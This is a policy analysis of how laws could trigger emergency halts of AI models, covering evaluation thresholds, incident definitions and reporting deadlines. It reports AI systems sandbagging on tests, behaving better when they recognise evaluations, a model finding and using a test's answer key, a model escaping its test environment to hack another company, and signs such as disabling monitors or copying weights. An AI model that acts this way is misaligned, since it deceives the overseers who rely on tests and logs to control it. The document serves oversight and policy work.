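The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and Critical if, for instance, it could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 lists "critical capability levels" for several kinds of danger and uses early-warning tests to flag a model before it reaches one. If a model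 does reach one, the company promises not to release it until an internal body has approved a written case that the risk is acceptable.

These thresholds are written descriptions, and company leaders decide whether a set of scores meets them. When the answer was unclear, they have sometimes chosen the more cautious option. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with weapons. OpenAI did much the same that July with ChatGPT Agent. A government could also treat failure to rule out a danger as a reason to act, but extra safeguards cost a developer far less than a halt does, which makes them easier to adopt on uncertain evidence.

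A statute could also allow an order when a model crosses a threshold set by its own developer. But developers can change their thresholds. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.1 by April 2026, and Meta published a second version of its framework the same year. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem. According to Rep. Trahan's office, large developers would have to set thresholds for catastrophic risk in their frameworks and follow them, and the Under Secretary for AI Security would write minimum requirements. Even so, a company that expected crossing its own threshold to trigger an order would have a strong incentive to set that threshold as high as the requirements allowed.

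### How a dangerous model can pass

A low score may only mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough, or that the model concealed what it can do, which is called sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, staged a contest to see whether testers could catch sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. One team trained five versions of an open model, Llama 3.3. Two of them did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A second team had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and using probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger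 and accusing all three honest models.

The testers then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still got only two of the five right, slightly worse than chance.

The testers did restore a sandbagging model's full performance with one technique, training it on a single correct answer to a question from the test. This sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was a poor way to tell the two apart. But an official deciding on an emergency order has little need to know whether a model was hiding a dangerous ability or only needed a hint, if one worked example is enough to bring it out. The honest models' improvement also suggests that ordinary testing understates what some models can do even when no one is hiding anything.

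The contest involved only five models, and the sandbaggers were artificial. A password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. The tests also had clear right answers, which many dangerous tasks lack. Detection has not become dependable since then. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) summarises research finding that probes behave differently from one model to the next and generalise poorly across types of deception.

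A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognise tests. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models questions such as whether the interaction looked like an attempt to get something done or to measure the model. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means that the model always rates a test as more test-like than a real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones, so models released since the study may well do better.

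That study shows what models can recognise when asked, but not that they think about it unprompted or act on it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic on a model's internal activity, which found signs of unprompted recognition in about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

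The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, altered how much models reasoned about being tested. The models took more covert actions when they did less of this reasoning and fewer when they did more, which is fairly direct evidence that some good behaviour in tests occurs because the model thinks it is being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. Both findings could be right, for different models and different kinds of behaviour. An official should probably discount a reassuring result somewhat, but nobody can yet say by how much.

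The discount could reverse a legal finding. In an invented example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the law tolerates up to 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often when it does not detect a test, its real rate is 25%, far over the limit. Running the same test more times would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not correct for this difference.

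The problem of models recognizing tests is worst when a test measures how a model tends to behave. A model that succeeds at a test of ability has that ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested. So officials can usually put more trust in a test that a model passes by breaking into a network than in one it passes by behaving well.

An evaluation may produce no result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A law that relies on such assessments has to specify what happens when none is issued. Otherwise, a model that can't be reliably tested because it recognises evaluations would be treated the same as a model that nobody has reason to worry about.

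### What fifty failures prove

Even a perfectly honest model, tested by people who did everything right, can pass by luck. Suppose evaluators ask a model fifty times to carry out a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of fifty failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this equal to 5%:

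(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

If a model fails in all fifty attempts, its true success rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 6%, or one success in seventeen attempts, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of the upper limit.

Suppose people send a model ten million requests a day and one in 100,000 is a serious attempt at the dangerous task. That makes 100 attempts a day, and at a 6% success rate about six of them would work. The same rate might not matter for a product with a few hundred users, unless one of them is an attacker who can keep trying. He would have roughly an even chance of at least one success in twelve attempts.

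More testing narrows the range, but slowly. It takes about 300 failures in a row to bring the upper limit down to 1%, and about 30,000 to bring it down to one in 10,000. Running 30,000 trials is affordable for a quick automatic test, but not for a task that takes a model several hours or that an expert has to grade.

One success in fifty attempts changes the assessment considerably because it shows that the model can do the task, but it shows much less about how often. That result is compatible with a true rate as low as about one in 1,000, so an official who wants to know how many people are in danger would need more runs. All these figures also assume that the fifty attempts resemble what real attackers would try. If the attackers are cleverer than the evaluators, the true limit is higher than the formula suggests, however many runs there are.

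### How a safe product can fail

Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards before testing its capabilities, because refusals would hide what it can do. The results therefore apply to a version that the public may never get. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so testing it without safeguards would have given both products the same score, despite Fable 5's much stronger protections.

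Testing only the protected version would be a mistake too, because safeguards fail. Even Anthropic's new filter lets a few attempts through, and an attacker who keeps trying may eventually succeed unless the company notices and closes his account. Somebody who steals the weights may be able to strip out the safeguards. Officials therefore need a score for the unprotected version, which shows how bad things could get, and one for the protected version, which shows how much of that danger ordinary users can reach today. A trigger that refers only to "evaluation results" doesn't specify which score counts, so a developer and the government would each pick the one that suited them.

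A score can also be too high because the model cheated. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a web research test called BrowseComp, guessed which test it was, found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the model got around the test by using the same skill the test was meant to measure. The score was no longer a valid measure of that skill, though a regulator might reasonably find the episode more worrying than a legitimate high score.

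### Stronger models are harder to measure

METR, a nonprofit evaluator responsible for much of the best-known work on measuring AI abilities, reports a "time horizon" for each model. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that by January 2026 its test suite had relatively few tasks left that the latest models could not do. When a model solves nearly every task, evaluators can't tell how far above the top of their scale it is. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

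Harder tasks help, but they are expensive because somebody has to measure how long people take to do them. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR did build a harder suite. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new evaluations, a job with no answer key, and its staff found none of them useful. The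 newest models had still moved from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it within a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks without an answer key to remain hard to establish. Planning an attack over several weeks is probably more like these tasks than like a coding problem that a computer can mark.

Even on checkable tasks, the exact time horizon is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much the results depend on its estimates of human working time. If those estimates were wrong by as much as people differ from one another, every time horizon would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 20 hours could then mean anything from about 9 to 46 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR had left out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling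 time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Evaluators know how fast models are improving much better than they know how capable any one model is. This makes evaluation results awkward to use as a trigger, because a trigger usually depends on whether a particular model has crossed a particular threshold.

### Automatic trigger, evidence or referral

A legislature could require a halt whenever a model scores above a set threshold on an evaluation. Developers would then have the certainty that Anthropic lacked in June, and officials could not ignore an alarming result.

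But an automatic trigger would carry every weakness of the test into the law. A developer could avoid a halt by testing less thoroughly, and a small change in method could move a model across the threshold. The threshold would also go out of date. Suppose that in November 2026 Congress had set it at a time horizon of 100 hours, nearly four times the best METR had measured. If the trend held, the leading models would reach it in about seven months, whether or not their safeguards had improved, and the government would have to halt all of them or hurriedly change the law. An automatic rule seems better suited to milder consequences, such as a duty to repeat the test with outsiders present.

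Another option is to treat the result as evidence for somebody to weigh. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, takes this approach in its draft British law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The bill would require developers to take precautions against "material" improvements in certain dangerous skills, including hacking, manipulating people and acquiring money independently. An improvement is material if a person with relevant expertise would see it as a meaningful increase in the skill. Ministers may set test methods and thresholds, but crossing a threshold is "evidence (but not conclusive evidence)" that the improvement was material.

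Under that rule, a developer could explain that its model crossed the threshold because it found an answer key. An expert could also find a material improvement in a model that stayed just under the threshold, for example because the testers had made little effort. Ministers would have to review the reasoning behind the precautions at least every six months. That is frequent for a government, but at the current pace time horizons would more than triple between reviews.

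The wording covers only the bill's ordinary precautions. The separate emergency power depends on whether the Home Secretary "reasonably believes" that a skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security. No test result is necessary. The Home Secretary would have to specify the evidence relied on, consider whether something less restrictive would do, and limit the direction to six months, renewable with a statement to Parliament. The word "approaching" is useful because it lets the minister take account of how fast models are improving, which evaluators measure relatively well. It also gives the minister wide discretion, because almost every frontier model could be described as approaching such a level.

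If that wording applied to emergencies, it would probably be the best available rule. The official could not treat a score as conclusive, but would find it hard to ignore one. However, developers would be unsure which result would bring an order, and the rule would depend on officials who can judge technical evidence quickly.

In the third use, the result has to establish less, because it only brings the matter to somebody with power to act. Under the referral rule in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organization must refer a finding of imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. The organization can see the developer's unredacted records and test results at any time, so it does not have to wait for the developer to disclose the risk.

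The assessor has 72 hours to refer a matter after making its determination. If a worrying score came in on 1 March and the assessor spent three weeks checking it, the referral would not be due until about 25 March. Some checking is sensible, because scores can easily mislead. But the assessor has no duty to tell the Secretary until it concludes that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, the same finding the Secretary would have to make to issue an order. It would make more sense to set a lower bar for a referral than for an order. Congress could require the assessor to refer any result above an agreed threshold within 72 hours of receiving it, along with any doubts about it, and leave the conclusion to the Secretary.

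The assessor may also be reluctant to refer the developer's main product for a possible shutdown, because the developer is its client and might drop it for doing so. The bill would forbid assessors to misrepresent material facts and require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on their independence. Neither measure would do much to stop an assessor from delaying.

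### The incentive not to look

Whichever use a legislature chooses, a bad result will hurt the developer more, and the easiest way to avoid bad results is to test less thoroughly. Without committing fraud, a company might stop after fifty tests without a bad result when it could have run 300, skip the extra training that would bring out hidden abilities, or follow a lawyer's advice not to write down a suspicion. In each case, outsiders would see only that the model passed its tests.

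The best defence of the Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing is that it lets engineers push a model as hard as they like without risking an order. But the exclusion would also prevent the Secretary of Homeland Security from acting on even the most frightening result they might find.

A developer can protect itself only so far by not knowing what its system can do. Amazon's researchers, not Anthropic's, found the jailbreak that led to the June order, and a developer that hasn't tested its own system is poorly placed to respond to someone else's findings. Developers also need to test for their own reasons, including the safety of their staff and customers. The incentive to avoid testing probably does the most harm by discouraging optional work, such as an extra week of testing that would have turned up something new.

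One reply is to make testing compulsory. A rule can specify the tests, the minimum number of attempts and the kind of elicitation. The one-example training that worked for Taylor and colleagues is concrete enough to put into a regulation, and they recommend that developers use it for now. Effort is harder to regulate. Two teams can follow the same written procedure and get different results because one is more skilled or more motivated. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they measured test recognition, where questions that worked well with one model came close to chance with others. Compulsory tests will set a minimum standard, but they won't get much more than that from a reluctant company.

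Outside testers deal with the motive more directly, since they lose nothing if a model does badly, provided the developer isn't paying them. But they still depend on the developer for much of what they know. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assurances, as its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes. A company determined to mislead could have given false answers.

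The public may not learn what outsiders find, either. In the autumn of 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. A statute could solve that particular problem by requiring the full version to be sent to the government in confidence.

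ControlAI's bill goes further by letting government inspectors require access to a system, test it without the developer watching or recording, and forbid the developer from keeping the contents of the test. This would stop a developer from training its next model to pass, though a model could still detect that the questions looked like a test.

The remaining reply is to protect people who disclose bad results. ControlAI's bill would require ministers to create a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution does not deter people who took the required precautions from reporting accidental results. Whistle-blowers would get anonymous channels, and immunity if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches. These protections matter a great deal because the bill's main offences carry up to life imprisonment, and especially because it presumes that there was a substantial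 risk once a developer's work has materially improved a dangerous skill, so a developer's own test could supply part of the case against it.

Immunity from prosecution doesn't stop the government from halting the model, however. The bill lets it issue emergency directions to a developer that has broken no rule, so a company that reports honestly may avoid prosecution and still lose its model for six months. Most companies would worry more about losing the model than about being prosecuted.

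The FRONTIER Act contains a more promising answer, though its sponsors may not have meant it as one. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. Each order must also state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. A company that finds a dangerous ability early, reports it and adds an effective safeguard could therefore avoid a halt, while one that ignores the danger until it is imminent would lose the chance to fix the problem first.

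## Serious incidents as a trigger

A real incident avoids most of the arguments about test methods, because investigators can interview victims and examine server logs and damaged machines instead of guessing what an attacker might have tried. An official will also find it much easier to defend an order stopping a model that has helped to wreck a hospital's computers than an order based on a test score.

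The drawback of waiting for an incident is that some of the harm has already happened, and how much depends on the kind of harm. Suppose criminals use a model to rob one small bank a day and would otherwise carry on for a month. An order at the end of the third day prevents nine-tenths of the robberies. But if somebody releases a pathogen made with a model's advice, they may have stopped needing the model months before anyone fell ill. Switching it off won't slow the outbreak, though it may keep someone else from getting the same advice. Computer worms can leave almost as little time to act. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within about ten minutes.

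Rep. Lieu said his AI Kill Switch Act was needed to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill's ten-death clause can prevent such harm only if the deaths occur slowly enough for someone to intervene.

### What each law counts as an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, covers theft of or tampering with model weights "that results in death or bodily injury" and loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury". Both categories require that at least one person be hurt or killed. The statute also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

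The July text of the FRONTIER Act uses almost the same list but omits the words about injury. The House of Representatives text requires reporting of any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and of "loss of control of such model", whether or not it hurts anyone. Both laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The FRONTIER Act counts such deception only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June discussion draft had left deception out.

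California's wording and the FRONTIER Act would treat OpenAI's breakout in July differently. Under California's wording, a model that escapes and hacks another company has not caused a reportable loss of control unless somebody is injured, though the developer might still have to report the incident as deception. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the breakout as soon as it knew.

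New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California in requiring actual harm for most incidents, but gives developers less time to report them.

The EU AI Act of 2024 has the broadest definition. A "serious incident" is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A hiring system that discriminated against applicants could qualify under the Act but not under any of the American texts. Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a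 death and 15 for most other serious harm.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Time to report | Can the incident alone justify a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | 15 days | No, it only has to be reported |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted, effective January 2027 | 72 hours | No, it only has to be reported |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | In force | "Without undue delay" | No, the Commission must make a separate judgment |
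| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | 72 hours | No, the Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | 15 days | Yes |

The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model if it decides that the step is necessary and appropriate, and it can fine the company for refusing. The EU links incidents to action more closely for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. National authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving an incident report, and under EU product rules those can include a recall. The EU is still phasing in its requirements for these systems.

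Even a detailed definition may leave developers unsure what to report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares "critical safety incident" with the wording of a 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. Such uncertainty would be much worse in a shutdown trigger than in a reporting rule, where a cautious company can simply report more than required.

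### When a model causes harm through a person

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing.

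It is hard to say who caused those break-ins. In ordinary negligence law, a criminal's deliberate act often breaks the causal chain between an earlier mistake and the harm, so the developer could argue that the hackers alone were responsible. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because its test is whether a developer's handling of a model will "materially contribute" to the harm. A contribution can be material even if someone else chose to do the damage, but the bill's definitions do not specify how large it has to be.

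The strictest reading would require that the harm would not have happened without the model. Suppose hackers make 100 attempts to break into power companies. Without the model 40 would succeed, and with it 50 do. The model has added ten break-ins, but nobody can tell which ten. For any one of the 50, the chance that the model made the difference is only

(50 − 40) / 50 = 20%

If officials had to show that the model probably made the difference in a particular break-in, none of the 50 would count. For any to count, the model would have to more than double the hackers' success rate. American courts have applied a similar doubling rule in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. It can be a reasonable way to decide who pays compensation, but it would be a serious mistake for a government to ignore a 25% rise in successful attacks on power companies.

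The calculation also leaves out attacks that nobody would have tried without the model. If the model's help raises the number of attempts from 100 to 300, the success rate might stay at 40% while the number of break-ins triples.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both exclude harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. The exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution, and it doesn't address harm that a model causes together with a person. The EU's "directly or indirectly" wording is easier to satisfy. It probably covers a model that supplied one useful step in a long plan, but it could also cover one that corrected the spelling in a ransom note.

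Officials will have to apply these words with poor evidence. The best evidence is usually the record of what the user asked and what the model answered, which the developer holds. That record may show that the model told a burglar how to disable an alarm, but not whether he already knew. If he used one company's model to find a weakness in the alarm and another's to write the code to exploit it, each company can blame the other.

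An emergency order doesn't need to settle any of this, because its purpose is to prevent the next attack. A trigger could ask whether somebody used the model in a serious incident and whether others could still use it in the same way. Logs can mostly answer the first question, and engineers can test the second by trying to use the model that way themselves. Courts could decide later how much of the damage the developer should pay for.

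### Adding up scattered losses

If a model acting without supervision locked the files of 5,000 small firms over a weekend and demanded ransoms, at an average cost of $250,000 per firm, the total would be $1.25 billion. That would exceed the FRONTIER Act's threshold for property damage if most of the cost came from destroyed data and equipment. The bill counts "intangible" property, so data should qualify. But the harm has to arise from "a single incident", which the bill does not define. The state laws contain the same requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A court could find one incident because the attacks had a single cause, or 5,000 because each firm was harmed separately, in which case none would come near the threshold.

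Insurers have fought for decades over what counts as a single event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers disputed whether two aircraft hitting two towers counted as one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. In 2004, juries reached different answers for different insurers because the policies were worded differently. A government can't wait three years to find out whether it had the power to halt an AI system.

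An AI statute could also borrow a rule from insurance for deciding which harms count as one incident. Contracts between insurers often treat all losses from one storm within a fixed period, commonly 72 hours, as one event. The statute could likewise add together all harm done by the same model in the same way within, say, 30 days. Although the period is arbitrary and a patient criminal could spread out attacks to stay below the limit, officials and developers would know which harms to count together.

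Deaths are easier to count than financial losses once someone knows they involve the same system. If a faulty system contributes to one death in each of ten hospitals, each hospital may blame a nurse or a bad batch of medicine. Only someone who receives reports from all ten can see the pattern. The developer may not receive them, since developers often don't learn what happened to a customer's patients.

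Losses take longer to value than an emergency allows. The NotPetya malware crippled the shipping company Maersk within hours in June 2017, but Maersk did not give investors an estimate until mid-August, when it put the loss at $200 million to $300 million. Even the lower figure is well above the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold. On the first afternoon, though, an official would have known that ships could not unload and office computers had stopped working, but not how much the losses would be.

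A better trigger would use things people can count on the first day, such as hospitals turning away ambulances or households without power. The EU definition partly does this by including disruption of critical infrastructure alongside damage to property. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to judge only what the harm could become. A rough estimate may be enough for that, so slow accounting is less of a problem than under the Kill Switch Act.

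### How quickly the government finds out

In the campaign that Anthropic described, the model often made several requests a second. At two a second, an automated attack would make about 520,000 requests in a 72-hour reporting period and 2.6 million in a 15-day one, so it could finish before either period ended.

The real delay can be longer, because the time limit in the FRONTIER Act starts only when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If an attack begins on 1 March and the developer reaches that point on 10 March, the report is due on 13 March. With a 15-day limit, it would be due on 25 March. The sponsors' June draft had the 15-day limit, according to the summary from Rep. Obernolte's office, so the July bill was a large improvement.

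SB 53, the June draft and the July bill all require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, that report goes to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction over the incident. The Commerce Department, which would have the power to stop the model, might not receive a report for 72 hours. The 24-hour rule would not cover an attack on the payments system that endangered nobody's life. The simplest fix would be to send the urgent report to both agencies and to extend the 24-hour rule to attacks on essential services.

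The reports may not help officials much in deciding whether to order a shutdown. According to Counsel Stack, SB 53 requires a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The FRONTIER Act's list is much the same, although the Under Secretary for AI Security could add to it by regulation. Officials would also want to know whether the attack was still going on, which accounts were involved, and whether blocking them would be enough. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, but the FRONTIER Act's reporting section sets no deadline for the review.

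Shortening the deadline for a full report would probably backfire. Anthropic needed ten days to work out the extent of the 2025 campaign, and a company that had to explain everything within six hours would either guess or copy out its logs. Developers could write a few lines within hours even during a crisis ("our model is attacking other people's systems, and we have not yet stopped it"), so a law could instead require that first and the details later.

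Delay matters less when the developer is already dealing with the problem. Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts as it found them, without needing an order. The emergency power is most useful against a company that can't stop the harm or has reasons not to admit it, and that company is also the most likely to report late. After the July breakout, Hugging Face, which OpenAI's model had hacked, publicly described the attack about five days before OpenAI did, though OpenAI may have told officials privately before then. Still, victims will sometimes report first, and the FRONTIER Act would sensibly let any member of the public file a report, although the Under Secretary would not have to read those reports.

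### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but didn't. If near misses counted as triggers, officials could act on evidence of something that had happened, without waiting for deaths.

Aviation has the longest experience with serious incidents. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then reviewed past records and counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The board found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ignored 13 years of monthly close calls, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 7613*, and had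 allowed a helicopter route that passed as little as 75 feet below landing jets.

A single near miss is a bad trigger for a shutdown. The looser definition produced about 13 events a day, and even the stricter one about two a month. An airport that closed after each one would hardly ever have opened. Near misses are most useful when somebody counts them and makes a specific repair. The 85 events pointed clearly to one badly placed route, and moving it would have cost very little.

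The FAA had the data and failed to act on it, so collecting reports is not enough. It also had no agreed definition of "close proximity encounters". Legislation summarised by PolicyRisk would give the agency 60 days to define the term and would require it to track these encounters, share the data with names removed, and report yearly on trends and fixes. The data could be used only for safety.

That last condition conflicts with using near misses as triggers. Since the 1970s NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of close calls. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. Pilots report their own mistakes under those terms, but they would report far fewer if each report could ground their airline. AI regulators have even more reason to worry about losing reports, because radar picks up a near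 miss between aircraft even if the pilots don't report it, while most evidence of a model's near miss is in the developer's logs.

Some near misses are serious enough to justify stopping a model at once, and asking what prevented the harm helps identify them. If a user asks for help with a nerve agent and a filter blocks the answer, the defence worked. Big developers probably see many such attempts, and a rising number would be worth knowing about, but no single attempt is an emergency. If a model escapes from its test environment and happens to attack a company that notices, luck prevented the harm. The same model might do far more damage next time, and nobody has yet shown that the developer can contain it.

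The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no category called a near miss, but it covers thefts, losses of control and deceptions that cause no harm, which are near misses. It may also cover disasters that could have been much worse. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" has no casualty figure attached, so an attack on a water supply that killed 12 people but could have killed hundreds might qualify. The phrase could also mean that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the full threshold is met, and the drafters should say which reading they intended.

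Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026 (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues say the revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards. So a breakout that hurt nobody would probably not violate a federal safety standard, and would matter mainly as a warning to the government and the outside assessors.

### Broad reporting duties and narrow powers

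In July, the FRONTIER Act's supporters seemed comfortable with pairing a broad reporting duty with a narrow emergency power. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, said the breakout that week was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". She was asking for disclosure, which the bill would have required.

There are good reasons to define reportable incidents more broadly than grounds for an order. An unnecessary report takes a few hours of a lawyer's time, while an unnecessary halt can take a product away from millions of people. Broad reporting also lets officials spot patterns that no single company can see. And a developer will be more willing to report a harmless failure if the report can't be used to close its business. The Kill Switch Act does not address this last point, because the incidents the Act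 requires a developer to report are the same ones that allow a shutdown.

The case against the gap is that learning about incidents protects nobody if the government can't act on them. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups argued in a September letter to Senate leaders that transparency will keep falling short unless binding federal standards accompany it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also complained that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. If a company reported three harmless escapes in a month, the Secretary of Commerce might still have no power to issue an order. Wider powers would remove one excuse for inaction, but they would not guarantee action, since the FAA had more power than that over the helicopter route and still did nothing.

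Nothing in the bill's reporting section stops the Secretary from using reports as evidence, so the gap is somewhat narrower than it looks. Three escapes in a month would be good initial evidence for a finding that a fourth could be catastrophic. A reportable deception would bring the Secretary even closer to such a finding, because deception is reportable only if it shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

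The bill also allows a milder response. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could require a very large developer to undergo an extra outside assessment at any time, without finding that a catastrophe was near. This suits a near miss well, because outside assessors can find out what went wrong while the model keeps running. But the bill sets no deadline for completing the assessment, and the power doesn't cover smaller developers, even though they can train models that are just as dangerous.

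## Loss of control over a system in use

Three of the AI Kill Switch Act's four covered incidents can occur without hurting anyone: interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment, and a "loss-of-control scenario". In the House of Representatives text, that scenario arises when a system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The definition gives four examples, including a system that obtains its own weights.

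Applying any of this requires looking at records, such as server logs, which show which commands a system issued and when. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can keep that text, known as the chain of thought. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that existing incident reporting leaves this reasoning out because it relies largely on public data. The Secretary could demand the text, because the bill includes a power to subpoena documents and testimony.

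### What logs can show

| Part of the definition | What logs can show | What needs a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing an unintended goal | The system's instructions and its actions | What it was aiming at, and what the developer or operator had in mind |
| Acting against instructions in a high-stakes setting | An instruction and a later action that contradicts it | Whether the system misread the instruction, and which settings are high-stakes |
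| Changing operating rules or safety restrictions | Which account changed a setting, and when | Whether the system's permissions covered the change |
| Subverting monitoring or shutdown | A monitor going silent just after one of the system's commands | Whether the system was trying to silence it |
| Gaining access to its own weights | The system opening or copying the file | Only whether anyone had authorised it |
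| Interfering with a shutdown instruction | When the instruction went out, and that the system kept running | Whether the system resisted or the switch was faulty |
| Concealing a capability, intention or action | A gap between what the system did and what it reported | Whether it hid the fact or merely left it out |

Access to the weights is the easiest to establish as fact. Concealing an "intention" is the hardest, since an investigator can only infer an intention from conduct. Repeated conduct makes that inference stronger. If a monitor fails once after a system's command, that might be an accident, but if staff restore it and the system's next command disables it again, an accident is hard to believe.

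The bill's wording makes even the clear cases harder. The four examples follow the words "including with respect to any of the following", so they look like illustrations of a system pursuing an unintended goal and may not be separate grounds. Suppose an operator tells an agent to back up an entire disk that also holds the agent's own weights, a file nobody had authorised it to touch. The developer's lawyers would argue that the agent was pursuing the goal the operator gave it, and they would probably win if the examples don't stand alone. The government would then have to prove an unintended goal in every case, even where the logs had seemed to be enough.

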